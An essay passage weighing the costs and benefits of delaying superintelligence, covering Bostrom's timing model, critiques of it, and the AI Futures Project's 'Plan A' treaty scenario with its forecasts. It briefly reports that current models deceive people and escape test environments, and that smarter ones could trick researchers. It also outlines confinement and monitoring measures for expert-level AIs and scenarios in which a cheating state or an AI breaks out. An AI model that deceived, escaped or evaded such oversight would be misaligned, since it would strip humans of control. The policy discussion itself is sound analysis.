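*k* might be large for failures that researchers can measure and close to zero for those they cannot. But if the starting risk is 20%, *k* needs to be only 0.8% a year to justify some delay, and a field that has barely begun to use automated researchers will probably achieve that. It is much harder to say whether *k* is closer to 0.02, in which case a five-year delay would reduce the risk slightly, or to 0.5, in which case it would remove most of it.

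### Whether safety research needs newer models

A halt might lower *k* by depriving researchers of the systems they most need to study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks the timing of a pause matters a great deal for this reason. Before human-level AI exists, researchers can work only on theory and weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its help. Bostrom therefore expects safety progress to be very rapid for the first weeks or months after that point, then fast for about a year, then slower as researchers run out of easier problems.

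However, current models already deceive people and break out of test environments, so researchers have plenty to study. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested also worked on larger models, although a model 4.7 times larger is still far from a superintelligence. A stronger model might not be a better subject, because tests on it could mislead researchers. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

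Suppose that halting now gives a *k* of 0.02, and halting later, with help from expert-level AI, gives a *k* of 0.5. The best survival rates are then 84% and 98%. Someone who believed these numbers should accept up to a 14% chance of disaster on the way to expert-level AI to get its help. If they thought the help would raise *k* only to 0.1, they should accept no more than about 10%.

MIRI and the supporters of a later pause disagree about both numbers. Barnett and Scher think nobody can inspect an AI's motives, so they see little reason to trust the research it produces. They also cannot rule out that humans will lose control of AI before development reaches the chosen stopping point.

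Stopping at the right point would be difficult in any case. In the example that Gan borrows, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, but the second half of that progress takes only about three months, so a government that waited until AI was halfway through that progress would have very little time to act.

### How delay could do harm

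Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause came too early, for instance, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it. If campaigners got no pause and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to warnings.

#### A sudden jump

The most serious objection to delay is that progress could speed up sharply when the limit ends. If computing power kept doubling every six months, the world would have about 1,000 times as much after a five-year pause. If methods also improved threefold a year, each chip would do the work that about 240 did before the pause. Within a few months, developers could then build models far more capable than the best ones from before the pause, and nobody would have any experience with the models in between.

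In the delay model, with *k* at 0.1, a five-year delay cuts the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 12%. The jump would have to make development nearly 60% more dangerous to cancel that benefit. With *k* at 0.02, making it 6% more dangerous would be enough. The rebound objection is therefore strong if safety research is slow and fairly weak if it is fast.

Governments could reduce the rebound by limiting chip production as well as chip use, and by raising the limit in steps. But raising it in steps works only if they end the limit deliberately. If a treaty collapsed in a crisis, every country would have a reason to use all its chips at once.

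#### Power and less careful builders

Like Max More, Bostrom worries that tight global enforcement could lead towards a totalitarian world. He thinks loose enforcement would leave AI to the least cooperative states. If enforcement carried a 0.5% yearly chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that were as bad as extinction, the best delay with *k* at 0.1 would fall from 23 years to 11. This risk is a good reason to limit the enforcers' powers and avoid a very long halt, but it does not rule out a shorter one.

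Who builds superintelligence after the delay also matters, because safety research helps only if developers use it. Bostrom points out that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, which would be less open and perhaps less skilled at alignment. A law that stopped only civilian companies could therefore raise *p* even while published safety research improved.

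He thinks the least harmful pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety. This pause needs no enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, which is too short for much research.

A pause might also never end. Bostrom suggests that the people with influence over the decision may always be fairly healthy and comfortable, so each generation of them would have good personal reasons to wait. Competition would normally prevent this, but might not if a single international body controlled the timing.

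### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom thinks superintelligence might save most of them, and he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. His paper counts only the interests of people alive today.

He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that an aligned superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If building it at once carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, it increases their life expectancy when

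(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how long it would be best to delay superintelligence for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. Very slow safety progress usually favours going ahead, because waiting gains little, while very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

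Bostrom's eight months is much shorter than the 23 years in the delay model, although both start with a 20% risk and assume similar progress in safety. They differ mainly in how they measure the harm of waiting. The delay model counts only extinction from other causes, at 0.2% a year, while Bostrom counts every ordinary death, at 2.5% a year, the constant rate that gives people 40 more years on average. Using 2.5% in the delay model reduces the best delay to zero.

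But 2.5% is much too high for the next few years. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year, whereas the actual number is about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than Bostrom's model implies. Using 0.75% in his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. The best wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because today's population would age during the delay. Other assumptions could shorten it further, such as life being much better after superintelligence.

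Bostrom warns readers not to focus too much on the numbers, and his general point still holds after the correction. Delay would do real harm, mostly to the old and the sick. But if the risk is 20% and safety research is fairly good, his argument seems to support waiting for years.

#### Whose interests count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves future people out. He finds this especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work helped make future generations central to the debate on extinction. Bostrom notes in his paper that he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. He says he has left the interests of future people for later work. Haggstrom replies that a writer is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, since policymakers may act on it.

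Haggstrom also thinks that most people, unlike those in the model, would not accept a large chance of everyone dying in return for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

Nobody has asked the world's cancer patients to consent to a delay either. But it is reasonable to demand more agreement before risking extinction than before imposing a delay, because people can end a delay if they change their minds but cannot reverse extinction. Governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, but many voters would care whether humanity continued at all, and Bostrom's calculation leaves out that concern.

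#### Pausing late

Bostrom advises moving quickly to human-level AI and then being ready to pause for months, or perhaps a few years, before using it widely. In one version of his model, developers test the system repeatedly during the pause. The best plan is then to go ahead early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This favours a pause that ends when a condition is met over one with a fixed term, provided the tests are informative and the people in charge are willing to act on them.

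### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for using a delay. The group's *AI 2040* describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

1. In 2029 the two countries agree not to race. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can inspect.
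2. In the early 2030s companies build stronger models under a shared ceiling on ability, which both countries raise at the same time.
3. In 2035 they stop at about the level of the best human experts and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment.
4. Around 2040, if they are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them control over a few decisions that could destroy civilisation, such as launching nuclear weapons. Development of superintelligence then resumes.

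Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains why the plan stops at expert-level AI. The methods that partly align today's models might still partly work at that level, and if they failed, people could confine the AIs with measures that would not hold a superintelligence. The data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people.

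Plan A is also meant to avoid going too slowly. The countries might hide about 1.5% of their chips, and the group estimates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to produce runaway progress. Treaties also tend to break down, and better chips and methods will eventually let small groups train dangerous models. The contributor adds that if the delay lasted too long, other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, would outweigh the danger from AI, which is the same trade-off as in the delay model.

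The plan answers two of the objections to delay quite well. Safety researchers get stronger models to study, and expert-level AIs also work on diseases, so patients get new medicines. But the plan is more vulnerable to a rebound. *A short summary of AI 2040* points out that it calls for many more data centres to speed up alignment research, which would be especially dangerous if the treaty collapsed before the research succeeded. By then the world would have vast numbers of chips and expert-level AIs ready to do AI research.

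Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers whether countries could deter a breakout by threatening to destroy the cheat's computers. If they took several days to detect a violation, the intelligence explosion might already be over. The cheat might also copy its model and methods elsewhere before the attack. A variant of Plan A would restrict the supply of chips instead of expanding it, which would leave less computing power for alignment research but make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous.

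The dates in Plan A are flexible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, thinks alignment is probably solvable but does not expect people to solve it in time.

### How soon the delay would have to begin

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, reported that the group's forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, put even odds on a "superhuman AI researcher" arriving before 2029. A company would rather have such a system and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months later, the group's forecasts were much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all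 expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The forecast changed mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, from which the forecasters infer that AI has already sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. Simply extending recent trends gives dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and admit that there may be errors. The forecast could easily change again because it depends so much on one report about one company, but several of their methods give roughly the same period.

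If they are right, Plan A's timetable is too slow, because its treaty would come about two years after the superhuman AI researcher is built. The group now wants the whole industry to pause first and governments to reach an international agreement afterwards. It warns that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. Astral Codex Ten estimated in July that the equipment for monitoring Plan A's data centres would take one to two years to prepare, so a pause that began in early 2027 would probably have to start without that equipment.
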